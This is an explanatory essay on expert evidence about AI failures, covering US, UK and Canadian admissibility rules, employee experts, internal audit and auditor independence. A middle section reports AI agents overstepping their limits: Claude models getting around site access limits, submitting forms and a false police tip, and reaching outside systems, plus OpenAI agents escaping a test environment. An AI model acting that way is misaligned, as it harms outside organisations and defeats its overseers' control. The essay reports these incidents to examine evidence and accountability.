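# Who May Give Technical Opinion Evidence About AI Systems in Incident Investigations and Audits

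## What technical opinion evidence is and where it is given

Technical opinion evidence consists of conclusions that specialists draw from facts for a decision-maker who lacks their knowledge. After an AI system has failed, records can often establish what it did, but specialists have to infer why it did so and whether competent engineers would have prevented the failure. The judge, juror, coroner, regulator or board member who must settle these questions is usually a lay decision-maker, meaning a person with no specialist knowledge of AI, even if they are expert in law or business. Courts have detailed rules on who may give this evidence. Public inquiries, accident investigators and auditors work under looser rules or different kinds of rules.

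An invented incident shows what is at stake. A software company keeps its customers' databases in order with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan a task and then issues commands to other software. The company is the deployer. A separate firm, the developer, trained the model. On a Monday the developer releases an update to the model, and on the Thursday night the agent deletes the patient records of one customer, a group of medical clinics. In the dispute that follows, people make four statements:

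1. The log contains a deletion command that the agent issued on Thursday night.
2. The update made such deletions more likely.
3. Normal testing before release would have caught the fault.
4. Releasing the update was unreasonable.

### Fact, opinion and judgement

An engineer who read the command in the log can report it as a fact witness, someone who tells what they perceived or did without adding an expert conclusion. Nobody perceived the update making deletions more likely, so concluding that it did requires comparing the old model with the new one and ruling out other causes, such as a change the deployer made to the agent's instructions in the same week. That conclusion is technical opinion, and a person whom a court allows to give it is an expert witness.

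The claim about testing is also an opinion, but it concerns professional practice. It depends on what tests competent developers were running at the time and whether those tests would have exposed this fault. Whether the release was unreasonable depends on all of this and on how much risk a company may impose on its customers to release earlier. Technical training does not equip an expert to decide how much risk is acceptable, so that judgement belongs to the decision-maker.

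The common law generally confines witnesses to what they perceived. Keegan (2024), in *Evaluating the Expert Witness in the Modern Legal Landscape*, traces the modern exception for experts to *Folkes v Chadd*, a 1782 case about whether an embankment near Wells Harbour in Norfolk had caused the harbour to deteriorate. The engineer John Smeaton was ready to testify on that question but, unlike most of the other engineers in the case, had not observed the harbour. The trial judge excluded his evidence as mere opinion. Lord Mansfield admitted it on appeal because Smeaton understood harbours and had reasoned from undisputed facts about tides, winds and shifting sand. An outsider who uses logs and test runs to study the deleted records is in much the same position as Smeaton.

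A Scottish court set out the limit of the exception in *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953). Experts give the judge or jury the criteria for testing the experts' conclusions, and the judge or jury then decides. Even an eminent expert's bare assertion carries little weight, because nobody can examine the reasoning behind it.

### Four settings

Four kinds of proceeding could take up the deleted records. They differ in who decides, by what standard, and in who controls the witnesses.

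| Setting | Who decides | Standard | Who controls who may speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge or jury | Civil cases: more likely than not. Criminal cases: beyond reasonable doubt | The judge, under rules of evidence |
| Public inquiry or inquest | The inquiry's chair or panel; a coroner, sometimes with a jury | Usually more likely than not, with more latitude for inquiries | The chair or coroner, who chooses the witnesses |
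| Safety investigation | The investigating body | The best-supported account of the causes | The body, which picks its own investigators and advisers |
| Audit | The auditor, then whoever relies on the report | The criteria stated for the audit | No one at a hearing; rules on independence and competence apply beforehand |

The clinics might sue the deployer or the developer, and a court would decide who pays. If the government were worried about AI agents in health care generally, it might set up a public inquiry. In the United Kingdom, the Inquiries Act 2005 leaves procedure largely to the chair and bars the panel from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. An inquest would be held only if someone had died. If a patient died because a drug allergy had disappeared from the records, a coroner in England would ask who had died, and how, when and where.

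A safety investigation aims to prevent the incident from happening again and assigns no legal blame. The best-known model is in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, determines the probable cause of an accident. A federal statute keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. An audit does not require an incident. It assesses a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion, for example on whether the developer followed its own release procedure.

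A conclusion reached in one setting is not automatically admissible in another. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for allegedly breaking charitable commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI wanted to tell the jury that an outside law firm had investigated the dismissal of its chief executive and that two state attorneys general had decided not to object to its restructuring. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers and negotiated with the attorneys general. It barred them from saying that a prominent firm had investigated independently, or what the attorneys general had decided. Nobody from either attorney general's office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine. A favourable audit of the developer in the records case could meet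 the same objection.

### The tests in US federal courts

In US federal courts, Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a witness who is not testifying as an expert to give an opinion only if it is based on what the witness perceived, helps the jury, and does not draw on scientific, technical or other specialist knowledge. The committee notes printed in the US Code's *Rule 702* (2023) give two examples from a Tennessee case: an ordinary witness with some experience may say that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes indicates a skull injury. By the same reasoning, a clinic manager could say that the agent seemed slower after Monday, but a witness would have to satisfy Rule 702 to say that the update had changed how the model interprets an instruction to tidy up old files.

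Rule 702 works in stages. The witness must have knowledge, skill, experience, training or education in the subject. The party calling the witness must then show the judge that each of these is more likely than not:

- the witness's specialist knowledge will help the jury or judge to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
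- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Suppose an expert runs each version of the model 10,000 times on similar tasks. The old version deletes records it should have kept in 2 runs, and the new version in 40. The method is sound enough to support the claim that the update made deletions more likely on those tasks. It supports a claim about Thursday night only to the extent that the test conditions resemble the clinics' database and the agent's instructions that night. The fourth requirement covers this step from the test results to the incident.

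The reliability requirement comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, in which the Supreme Court in 1993 told trial judges to act as gatekeepers against unreliable expert testimony. The Court listed five factors they could consider: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. In 1999, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* extended the judge's duty to technical and experience-based testimony, so it also applies to a safety engineer who does not claim to be giving scientific evidence.

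An expert need not satisfy all five factors. Judges also consider whether the conclusion goes too far beyond the data, whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations, and whether the expert has been as careful as they would be in the same work outside court. General acceptance helps little if the discipline itself is unreliable, and the Supreme Court gave astrology as an example. Experience alone can be a sufficient basis for an opinion, but the witness must then explain how it leads to the conclusion. An engineer who has worked on software releases for twenty years could testify about normal testing, but she would have to explain how those releases support her opinion.

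Lawyers distinguish admissibility (whether the decision-maker may hear the evidence) from weight (how much it counts once heard). The amendment to Rule 702 that took effect in December 2023 concerned this distinction. Many judges had been admitting experts whose opinions had a doubtful basis or who had applied their method in a doubtful way, reasoning that the jury could discount them. The rules committee called this a mistake. The amended text expressly puts the burden on the party offering the expert, and it requires the opinion to stay within what the method can support. The committee's notes add that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty where their method is subjective.

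Many objections to an expert's work still affect how much weight the opinion gets rather than whether it is admitted. In the committee's example, an expert who has a sufficient basis but has not read every existing study can still testify, and the other side can attack the omission in front of the jury. An expert comparing two versions of a model who never obtained the old one might be excluded, because the comparison would lack a sufficient basis. The party offering the expert has to prove that the opinion is reliable, but not that it is correct, so a judge can properly admit two experts who contradict each other.

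In the OpenAI case, the court applied this test to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk put forward as an expert on AI safety. It found him qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively, then assessed each of his four opinions separately. It admitted three: that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks without further work on understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks. OpenAI objected that Russell had offered no view of its own safety practices, but the court answered that his general opinions could still help the jury on Musk's theory of the case. It excluded the fourth opinion, on potential catastrophe, because Russell had cited other people's probabilities of human extinction without analysing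 them or adopting them as his own.

Sometimes no human expert gives the opinion. The deployer might run the logs through an AI analysis tool and offer the output as an explanation of the deletion, with testimony only from the technician who ran the tool. It is unclear whether Rule 702 covers this. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output, and the latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the tool reliably produced it. The advisory committee revised the proposal in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it, and plans further study (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

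### The tests in England and Scotland

Civil courts in England and Wales control experts earlier and more tightly. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the section of the Civil Procedure Rules on experts, no party may call an expert or rely on an expert's report without the court's permission. The court must restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. Where both sides want evidence on the same issue, the court may order them to share a single joint expert. It may also appoint an assessor with relevant skill to assist the judge. Experts owe a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. The court may also order a party to write down and hand over information that the other side cannot reasonably get, which could matter a great deal in an AI case. For the deleted records, the developer might have to set out in writing what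 the update changed.

The duties of expert witnesses in England go back to a 1993 judgment about a fire on a ship, the *Ikarian Reefer*. The insurers said that the owners had connived at setting the ship on fire, according to the law report in vLex's *National Justice Compania Naviera SA v Prudential Assurance Company Ltd (Ikarian Reefer)*. The judge complained that some of the experts had misunderstood their role and so helped to lengthen the trial, and he set out what he expected of them. Keegan condenses the list to seven duties. Experts should produce their evidence independently and give unbiased opinions. They should state the facts and assumptions they rely on, including material facts that count against their opinions, and say when a question falls outside their expertise or the data are too thin for a firm view. They should tell the other side if they change their minds, and hand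 over the material behind their reports.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these duties in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (Hodge and Reed, 2016). Miss Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, slipped on an icy path on her way to a client and injured her wrist. Her side called Lenford Greasly, an engineer and former factory inspector who had carried out or revised between 50 and 100 risk assessments. He explained how anti-slip attachments for shoes work and cited research on their effect. He also reported that at least six Scottish local authorities gave them to their home carers, though two of these authorities began doing so only after 2010, the year of the accident. Just as he covered both how the attachments work and what comparable employers do, an expert on the deleted records would have to cover both the model and the testing that other developers do.

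A lower court had held that Greasly should not have given his view that the employer had breached safety regulations, since that was a legal question for the judge. 2 Hare Court (2016), a barristers' chambers, reports that the Supreme Court overturned that court's findings on his evidence. It set out four considerations for admitting an expert:

- whether the evidence will assist the court;
- whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience;
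- whether the witness is impartial in presenting and assessing the evidence;
- whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience underpins it.

### Four questions

The American and British tests overlap enough to be summarized as four questions: does the decision need an expert, is this person qualified, is the method reliable, and is the person impartial enough? A decision needs an expert only if an untrained person could not settle the point unaided. For example, an untrained person can see that a clinic without its records has a problem, so that point does not need an expert.

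Courts look beyond a person's title when deciding whether they qualify as an expert. Keegan describes a 2023 English family case in which a mother challenged a psychologist who was not registered with the relevant professional bodies. "Psychologist" was not a protected title, and the court held that judges decide who counts as an expert and should give reasons when they instruct someone unregistered. In 2021, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a government caseworker as an expert on modern slavery. He decided such cases as part of his job and was working towards a doctorate in the field, but routine experience of deciding cases did not by itself make him an expert in a criminal trial.

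Both the expert and the expert's field must be reliable. The Law Society of Scotland's *Experts reassessed* summarises the Scottish requirement that the knowledge be organised or recognised well enough for a court to accept it as reliable. This requirement is awkward for AI, where respected researchers may use methods that are only a year or two old.

American and British courts treat an expert's impartiality differently. Rule 702 does not require it, and American courts mostly leave an expert's loyalties to cross-examination. In Britain, a court can exclude a witness for partiality, although whether employment by a party amounts to partiality is a separate question. Bias can also arise without a financial interest. Police in a Northern Irish criminal case gave audio analysts a transcript that already named the speakers, the analysts agreed with it to a considerable extent, and the judge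 excluded their report. An expert who reads the developer's explanation of the deletion before opening the logs runs the same risk.

An expert who gets past all four questions may still fail to persuade. Keegan describes a doctor who assured a Northern Irish court that an inherited condition explained a child's injuries. The court heard his evidence but rejected it because he had used the mother's account selectively and left out significant facts to prove his hypothesis.

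### Audits have no judge at the door

An auditor gives an opinion in writing to a regulator, a customer or the developer's board, and nobody rules on whether it is admissible. Independence and competence rules serve the purpose that admissibility rules serve in court. Independence rules restrict ties between the auditor and the organisation under audit, just as financial auditors may not own shares in a client. Competence rules require the auditing body to have people with the right training. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets both kinds of requirement for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI.

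These rules are weaker than a judge's review in one respect, because they apply to the auditor once, before the work starts, and not to each opinion in the report. The court that heard Musk's motion could admit three of Russell's opinions and strike out the fourth. A qualified and independent auditor might have strong evidence that the developer skipped a required test but very little that the test would have saved the clinics' records, and independence rules would not separate the two findings. Readers of the report have to do that themselves, often without the means. An auditor can help by stating what access the audit had, whether to logs, model weights, documents or staff, and which conclusions depend on it.

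### What an "AI expert" knows

"AI expert" is not a protected title, just as "psychologist" was not in the family case. There is no general licence for AI experts, and the term covers at least four kinds of knowledge.

Someone who knows machine learning understands how training changes a model's behaviour and how to compare two versions fairly. Knowledge of the particular system is much narrower and covers what the update contained, what instructions and permissions the agent had, and which safeguards were on that Thursday. Safety engineering is older than AI and concerns how organisations find hazards, test before release, limit what a component can do and recover when it fails. A specialist in the field of use, here clinical records, would know whether clinics ever delete records in bulk, perhaps to merge duplicates, and so whether the command should have alarmed anyone watching.

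Stating that the update made deletions more likely requires expertise in machine learning and knowledge of the system. The statement about normal testing requires expertise in safety engineering and familiarity with what other developers do, which a researcher who has never shipped a product may lack. Few people can cover all four, and an expert qualified in one can easily end up answering questions about another, which is why the *Ikarian Reefer* duties include saying when a question falls outside one's expertise. US federal judges now have some help in noticing when this happens, because the latest edition of their reference manual on scientific evidence has separate new guides to computer science and artificial intelligence, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

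Outsiders can study machine learning, safety engineering and clinical record-keeping, but it is harder for them to learn about a particular system. In the records case, the people who know best what Monday's update changed work for the developer. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, argue that AI expertise is increasingly concentrated inside AI companies or costly to obtain, and that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone outside can examine the version at issue.

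## The case for hearing the developer's own staff

People who favour hearing a developer's staff argue that a decision-maker needs their opinions about a failure as well as their account of the facts. In the records case, the developer's engineers know what went into Monday's update and which earlier versions they rejected. They can search every customer's logs for similar deletions, whereas an outsider may receive only one customer's. They may have unreleased tools for examining the model, and they may remember a near miss in testing that nobody wrote up. They can also start work on Friday morning, while an expert for the clinics might wait months for access.

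On this view, leaving staff out forces everyone else to guess. If engineers changed how the model treats old files, an outside expert who does not know this must infer it from the agent's behaviour, and may settle on the wrong cause. Staff may be biased, but a lawyer can expose that by questioning them, whereas questioning cannot give an outside expert knowledge that only the staff have.

An English trial in 2007 tested this argument. The operator of the Sellafield nuclear site had sued German power companies over unpaid bills for reprocessing spent fuel. The companies answered that the operator had misrepresented how much fuel its plant could handle, and the dispute went back to design work from the 1980s. In the judgment, which The National Archives publishes, Mr Justice Briggs noted that some documents were missing and that nobody could fully reconstruct the engineers' computer simulations,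 let alone run them. A court examining an AI model that its developer had retired would be in a similar position.

The operator's main witness was Nigel Donaldson, the head of the plant's technical department, who had worked at Sellafield for about thirty years. He gave evidence on the facts and, as an expert, on whether the operator had reasonably concluded that the plant could process 7,000 tonnes of uranium in ten years. The judge, Briggs, treated Donaldson's full-time employment as a major factor in weighing his opinions. But experts on reprocessing were hard to find, and foreign plants ran under different constraints. Donaldson could also visit the site and question colleagues in a way that independent experts could not. Briggs found, in a passage reproduced in The Academy of Experts' *British Nuclear Group Sellafield Ltd v Gemeinschaftskernkraftwerk Grohnde GmbH & Anor*, that Donaldson's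 preparation, experience and involvement with the plant had "largely made up for" his lack of independence.

The judge heard the operator's employee, and even praised him, but still ruled against the operator on part of the case. According to Keating Chambers' *British Nuclear Group Sellafield Ltd v (1) Kernkraftwerk Brokdorf GMBH & Co*, the power companies could rescind side agreements for 1,000 tonnes of fuel because the operator had misrepresented its capacity, though they remained bound by the main agreements for 6,000 tonnes.

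### Four kinds of insider

Insiders differ in what they know and in what they stand to lose. The engineer who built the part that failed knows the design better than anyone and can say what she changed and why. Asking her whether the design was sound is riskier, because she would be assessing her own work. At Sellafield, the director who had recommended the higher capacity told the court that he had reasonable grounds for doing so. Because he was not testifying as an expert, the other side did not need to challenge that opinion. Donaldson, by contrast, had taken no part in the decision.

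Fenwick Elliott's *Essex County Council v UBB Waste (Essex) Ltd* describes a 2020 case in which an outside consultant had the same difficulty. His firm had billed many hundreds of thousands of pounds for work on a waste project, and the judge held that this was itself a conflict of interest. The judge also criticised him for failing to see the problem with devising the company's strategy and then giving an expert opinion on it.

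The safety researcher who tested the update did not design it, and she is probably the best person to explain how the new model differs from the old one. She knows which tests the team ran, what the results were and which tests it dropped for lack of time. She is less well placed to judge the claim that normal testing would have caught the fault, because it is a criticism of her own work.

The internal auditor can say whether the developer followed its own release procedure, but he neither built nor tested the model and may know little about why the agent issued the command. A former employee no longer depends on the developer for a salary, but may still own shares in it or hold a grudge against it, and has no first-hand knowledge of what happened after they left.

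### Employment and the rules of evidence

In US federal civil cases, Rule 26(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires a party to give the other side a full report signed by any expert it hires for the case, or by any employee whose duties regularly involve giving expert testimony (Supreme Court of the United States, *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, 2010). The report sets out every opinion with its reasons, the facts or data the witness considered, and the witness's pay, publications and recent court appearances. For any other employee, the party need only disclose the subject of the expert evidence and a summary of the facts and opinions.

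The developer could therefore call its safety researcher as both a fact witness and an expert without a full report. The committee notes to *Rule 26* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure give employees who do not regularly testify as an example of witnesses who may do both. The clinics would get less notice of her opinions, but they might learn more about how she prepared. The rule protects most communications between a lawyer and an expert only when the expert has to write a report, so the clinics' lawyers could ask the researcher what the developer's lawyers had told her, unless privilege or another protection applied. The law firm Brooks Kushman (2026) warns that a court may limit or exclude testimony if a party makes the wrong kind of disclosure for a witness. The researcher's opinion would still have to satisfy Rule 702 to be admissible.

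An influential English case on employee experts began when tenants sued Leeds City Council over the condition of their home. The experts were to address whether rising damp or condensation had caused the problems. The council wanted to call a Mr Broadbent, who had spent nearly ten years in its claims investigation section, but a district judge refused because Broadbent worked for the council. Estates Gazette's *Field and another v Leeds City Council* reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed with that reason in 1999, saying that employment may reduce the weight of an expert's evidence but does not disqualify the expert. Lord Woolf encouraged authorities that planned to use their own staff to train them in an expert's duties. The council still lost its appeal because Broadbent had not written a report, so the court could not assess what he had to offer.

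The tenants' lawyer had argued more narrowly that a man whose job was to investigate claims against the council could hardly be objective about one of them, and Woolf took this objection seriously. At an AI developer, it would count more against an employee who handles customers' claims than against a researcher who regularly reports faults in the company's models.

In 2003 Mr Justice Nelson summarised the English principles on experts connected to a party in *Armchair Passenger Transport Ltd v Helical Bar Plc and Another*, where the proposed expert had once been a senior employee of the defendant. The court asks whether the person has relevant expertise, and whether they know their duty to the court and are willing and able to carry it out despite the connection. It looks at the nature and extent of the connection, not at whether an onlooker would suspect bias. The judge must also consider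 the alternatives to hearing the witness. This could be decisive in an AI case, because the court might have nobody else who had worked with the model.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *WBLI c. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), which lawyers usually call *White Burgess*, turned these ideas into a two-stage test. Shareholders had sued their company's former auditors for negligence after another accounting firm found what the shareholders saw as problems in the auditors' work. The shareholders' expert was a partner in a different office of that second firm. The auditors objected that she could be personally liable if the court rejected her firm's approach. The first judge excluded her evidence because an expert must both be independent and appear independent. The Supreme Court rejected that standard and held that her evidence was admissible.

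At the first stage of the Canadian test, the expert must be able and willing to give the court fair, objective and non-partisan help. An expert who argues a party's case fails the test. The expert's own statement accepting this duty is usually enough, but if the opponent shows a realistic concern that the expert cannot or will not comply, the party calling the expert must prove that the expert more likely than not can and will. At the second stage, the judge weighs any remaining doubts about independence against the usefulness of the evidence. The court expected exclusion at the first stage to be rare and said that employment alone would not justify it in most cases. It was more concerned about experts with a direct financial interest in the result, a very close family tie to a party or probable professional liability if the court rejected their opinion.

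The Canadian judges found the English approach similar to their own. They found that Australian and US federal courts generally treated an expert's objectivity as affecting the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. US courts even allowed people to testify as experts in their own cases. In all four countries, being employed by a party is a reason for caution but rarely bars an expert from testifying.

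These cases offer little guidance on shares, which many AI developers give their staff. The Supreme Court of Canada mentioned an Ontario expert whom a court had excluded partly because 40 per cent of his pay depended on winning. A safety researcher's share options do not depend on a single verdict in that way. But if the clinics were suing for an amount that could bankrupt the company, the difference would be small, and a court applying the Canadian test would have good reason to ask what she owned. A court that admits an employee's opinion can also give it too much weight, as British courts did in the prosecutions based on the Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

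### Independence inside the firm

Internal audit is a long-established way to get a less partial opinion from an employee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work at an AI developer. The head of internal audit would report to the board or its audit committee, not to the managers whose work is under review. The auditors would be separate from the product and safety teams, and their incentives would not depend on releasing models. An engineer who joined the audit team would have to wait before reviewing controls she had recently helped design.

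Internal auditors are also supposed to have unrestricted access. In the records case, they could interview the team that approved the update, read its incident records and compare the test results with the release procedure without moving sensitive material outside the company. They could later check whether the developer had fixed the problems they found. An outside auditor would have to negotiate for much of this.

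The developer still pays its internal auditors, though, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see their audits as the company assessing itself. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and the obvious recruits come from the teams they would have to audit. The auditors' findings go first to the board, which may have approved the release. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer might release three new models between audits.

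An audit of procedures can also miss the technical failure. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies for recording risks and handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them. Similarly, an auditor might correctly conclude that the AI developer had followed its release procedure, even though the procedure included no test for unwanted deletions.

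Some developers add outside reviewers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its *2025 pilot risk report* that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the analysis. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. The reviewers were independent of the company's pay and management, but they still depended on what its staff told them.

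### Anthropic's report on its own models

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including submitting forms and getting around limits on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had built the models, run the tests and employed the people who investigated what went wrong.

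Anthropic found these cases by reading transcripts of its own evaluations, as Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains. The transcripts record the instructions a model received and what it did at each step, while the organisations it contacted saw only what arrived at their websites. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing and left the name and contact fields blank. The police system marked the tip as spam, whereas Anthropic could connect it to a particular model and task. One of the models in the report was an unreleased research model, which outsiders could not have tested.

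Anthropic concluded that most of the behaviour was persistence, meaning a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company thought the model behind the police tip was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said its view might change with further analysis. The company also judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the report did not name the outside organisations because some of them had asked it not to.

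These conclusions deserve different degrees of trust. The model sent the form, a fact that both the transcript and the police's own records support. The statement that it was producing example content is an opinion about why it did so, and only people with the transcript can check it. The judgement that the impact was minimal depends least on inside knowledge, since the people who received the messages can also judge the harm. The Philadelphia police said that their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide.

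The police also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The tip arrived on July 18 and, by their account, Anthropic discovered it on September 28. Anthropic had started reviewing transcripts in July, prompted by OpenAI's admission that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. A developer's early access to evidence is therefore an advantage only if its staff examine that evidence. Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically, and it stopped its internal evaluations from using the live internet.

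An earlier set of incidents supports the case for hearing staff more strongly. Anthropic reported in July that models in its cybersecurity tests had reached real outside systems, in some cases as early as April. It stopped all such tests the day its review found the first signs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports the company's finding that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had given them access. Someone who saw only the attacks might have concluded that the models had broken out of a closed environment.

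The mistake explains how the models got online, but not whether they would have behaved differently had they known the targets were real. The UK AI Security Institute later examined that question for an incident in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a later search of the company's internal evaluations found more configuration mistakes, but none that led to the compromise of systems outside the test environment. Outsiders cannot repeat that search without the transcripts, so for now they must rely on Anthropic's word.

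### Former staff and whistleblowers

Former employees can speak about a developer without risking their jobs. Three of the witnesses of fact at Sellafield had retired or moved on, and the judge thought well of all of them. He found that Grahame Smith, who had run the site, did not want to protect his old employer or his own reputation. Michael Jeal, who had led the computer simulations, did not favour the company, although he defended his own work. William Wilkinson was honest but remembered less, and could not recall what a key missing document had contained. Former staff cannot go back and look things up as Donaldson could.

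In the records case, a former safety researcher might testify that managers had shortened the testing period for earlier updates. That would be fact evidence, and the clinics' lawyers could use it to work out which documents to ask for. Her opinion that Monday's update was defective would be much weaker if she had left the developer the year before and never seen the update. She could strengthen that opinion by examining the update with whatever access the court gave the clinics' experts, and her experience would help her know where to look.

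Confidentiality terms may keep a former employee from volunteering technical evidence. AI developers commonly require staff to keep technical information secret after they leave. OpenAI went further and had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, until press reports in May 2024 led it to abandon the practice. In US litigation, a private agreement does not ordinarily excuse a witness from answering questions under a court order. Legal privilege may still protect what the company's lawyers told the employee. For trade secrets, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge restrict who sees the information instead of excluding it.

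English courts also do not necessarily disqualify an expert who knows the other side's confidential information. In *Meat Corporation Of Namibia Limited v Dawn Meats (UK) Limited*, as reported by The Academy of Experts, a High Court judge allowed an expert to act although she had received privileged and confidential information. He limited that conclusion to the facts of the case, so a former employee who had discussed the incident with the developer's lawyers could not count on the same result.

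California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects current employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

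Deleting one clinic group's records would fall far short of a catastrophic risk. A safety researcher at the developer could still rely on SB 53 if she reasonably believed that the company had broken the act, for example by ignoring its published safety framework. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws to the authorities. But SB 53 does not give her a right to go to the press or the clinics' lawyers with her concerns, and its definition of a protected employee does not expressly include contractors or former employees.

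## The case for experts with no stake in the developer

The opposing view is that people should not give opinions on a system if they have an interest in its success. Its supporters accept that the developer's staff know the most about recent updates to it. They want those staff to hand over the logs and the model, testify to what they saw, and leave the conclusions to someone who gains nothing from a particular answer.

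Their main argument concerns the choices behind an opinion, most of which a decision-maker never sees. An expert on the deleted records has to choose which logs to read first, which test tasks resemble the clinics' database and when to stop looking for other causes. If she wants the update to be blameless, she may stop once she learns that the deployer changed the agent's instructions in the same week. Every sentence of her report could be true, and a lawyer questioning her might not think to ask about the test she did not run. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue even when they do not intend it. It adds that forensic scientists had to develop safeguards because neither expertise nor good intentions protected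 them from bias.

A second argument is that much of the evidence on an AI system is confidential, so the public has to trust somebody's account of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to doubt companies that check their own work, given the record of self-checking in other industries. They do not consider an internal audit team independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper on verification organisations, made a similar complaint in a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She said that companies write their own tests and grade themselves, which can bias the results and makes it hard to compare companies.

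Hiring an outside expert may not solve the problem if the company picks and pays that expert. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators.

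Employment by a party rarely bars an expert from testifying in court, so requiring experts to have no stake in the developer would be stricter than the law. The requirement fits audits better, because a statute, a standard or a contract can set the conditions before anyone starts work.

### What independence consists of

Financial auditors have long had to decide which ties matter. Their international code of ethics names five threats to an auditor's objectivity:

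- **Self-interest:** the auditor gains or loses by the finding.
- **Self-review:** the auditor has to judge their own earlier work.
- **Advocacy:** the auditor has promoted the client's position.
- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic.
- **Intimidation:** the client puts pressure on the auditor, or the auditor expects it to.

Pay is the most obvious source of self-interest. The worst arrangement is a fee that depends on a favourable finding, and almost every set of rules forbids it. A fixed fee is better, but the expert may still hope that the client will hire her again.

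An expert's shares in the developer can matter more than her fee. Suppose a consultant charges the developer $30,000 for a report on the deleted records and owns $200,000 of its shares. If a finding that the update was faulty would lower the share price by 20 per cent, she would lose $40,000 by reaching it. A rule about fees would not cover that conflict. Someone whose pension fund holds a small amount of the same shares also has a financial tie, but it is unlikely to change their opinion.

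The prospect of future work creates both self-interest and intimidation. An evaluation firm may need the developer's money and its permission to test the next model, and the developer can withhold both without giving a reason. Accountants address part of this problem by monitoring how much of a firm's income comes from one client, and Brundage and colleagues report typical warning levels of 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Evaluation firms would find it hard to stay below these levels because there are so few frontier developers (the companies that build the most advanced models). A firm that earned all its fees equally from six of them would get about 17 per cent from each.

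An expert who helped build the system, or advised on it, has to review their own work, as the consultant in the Essex waste case did. A firm that designed the developer's release tests, for example, could hardly give an impartial opinion on whether normal testing would have caught the fault. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, as US law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients since 2002.

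Social ties are harder to write rules about. AI evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same professional and social networks, and many have worked in both roles. An evaluator may find it easier to write that a team's tests were inadequate if the team members are strangers than if she will meet them at a conference next month.

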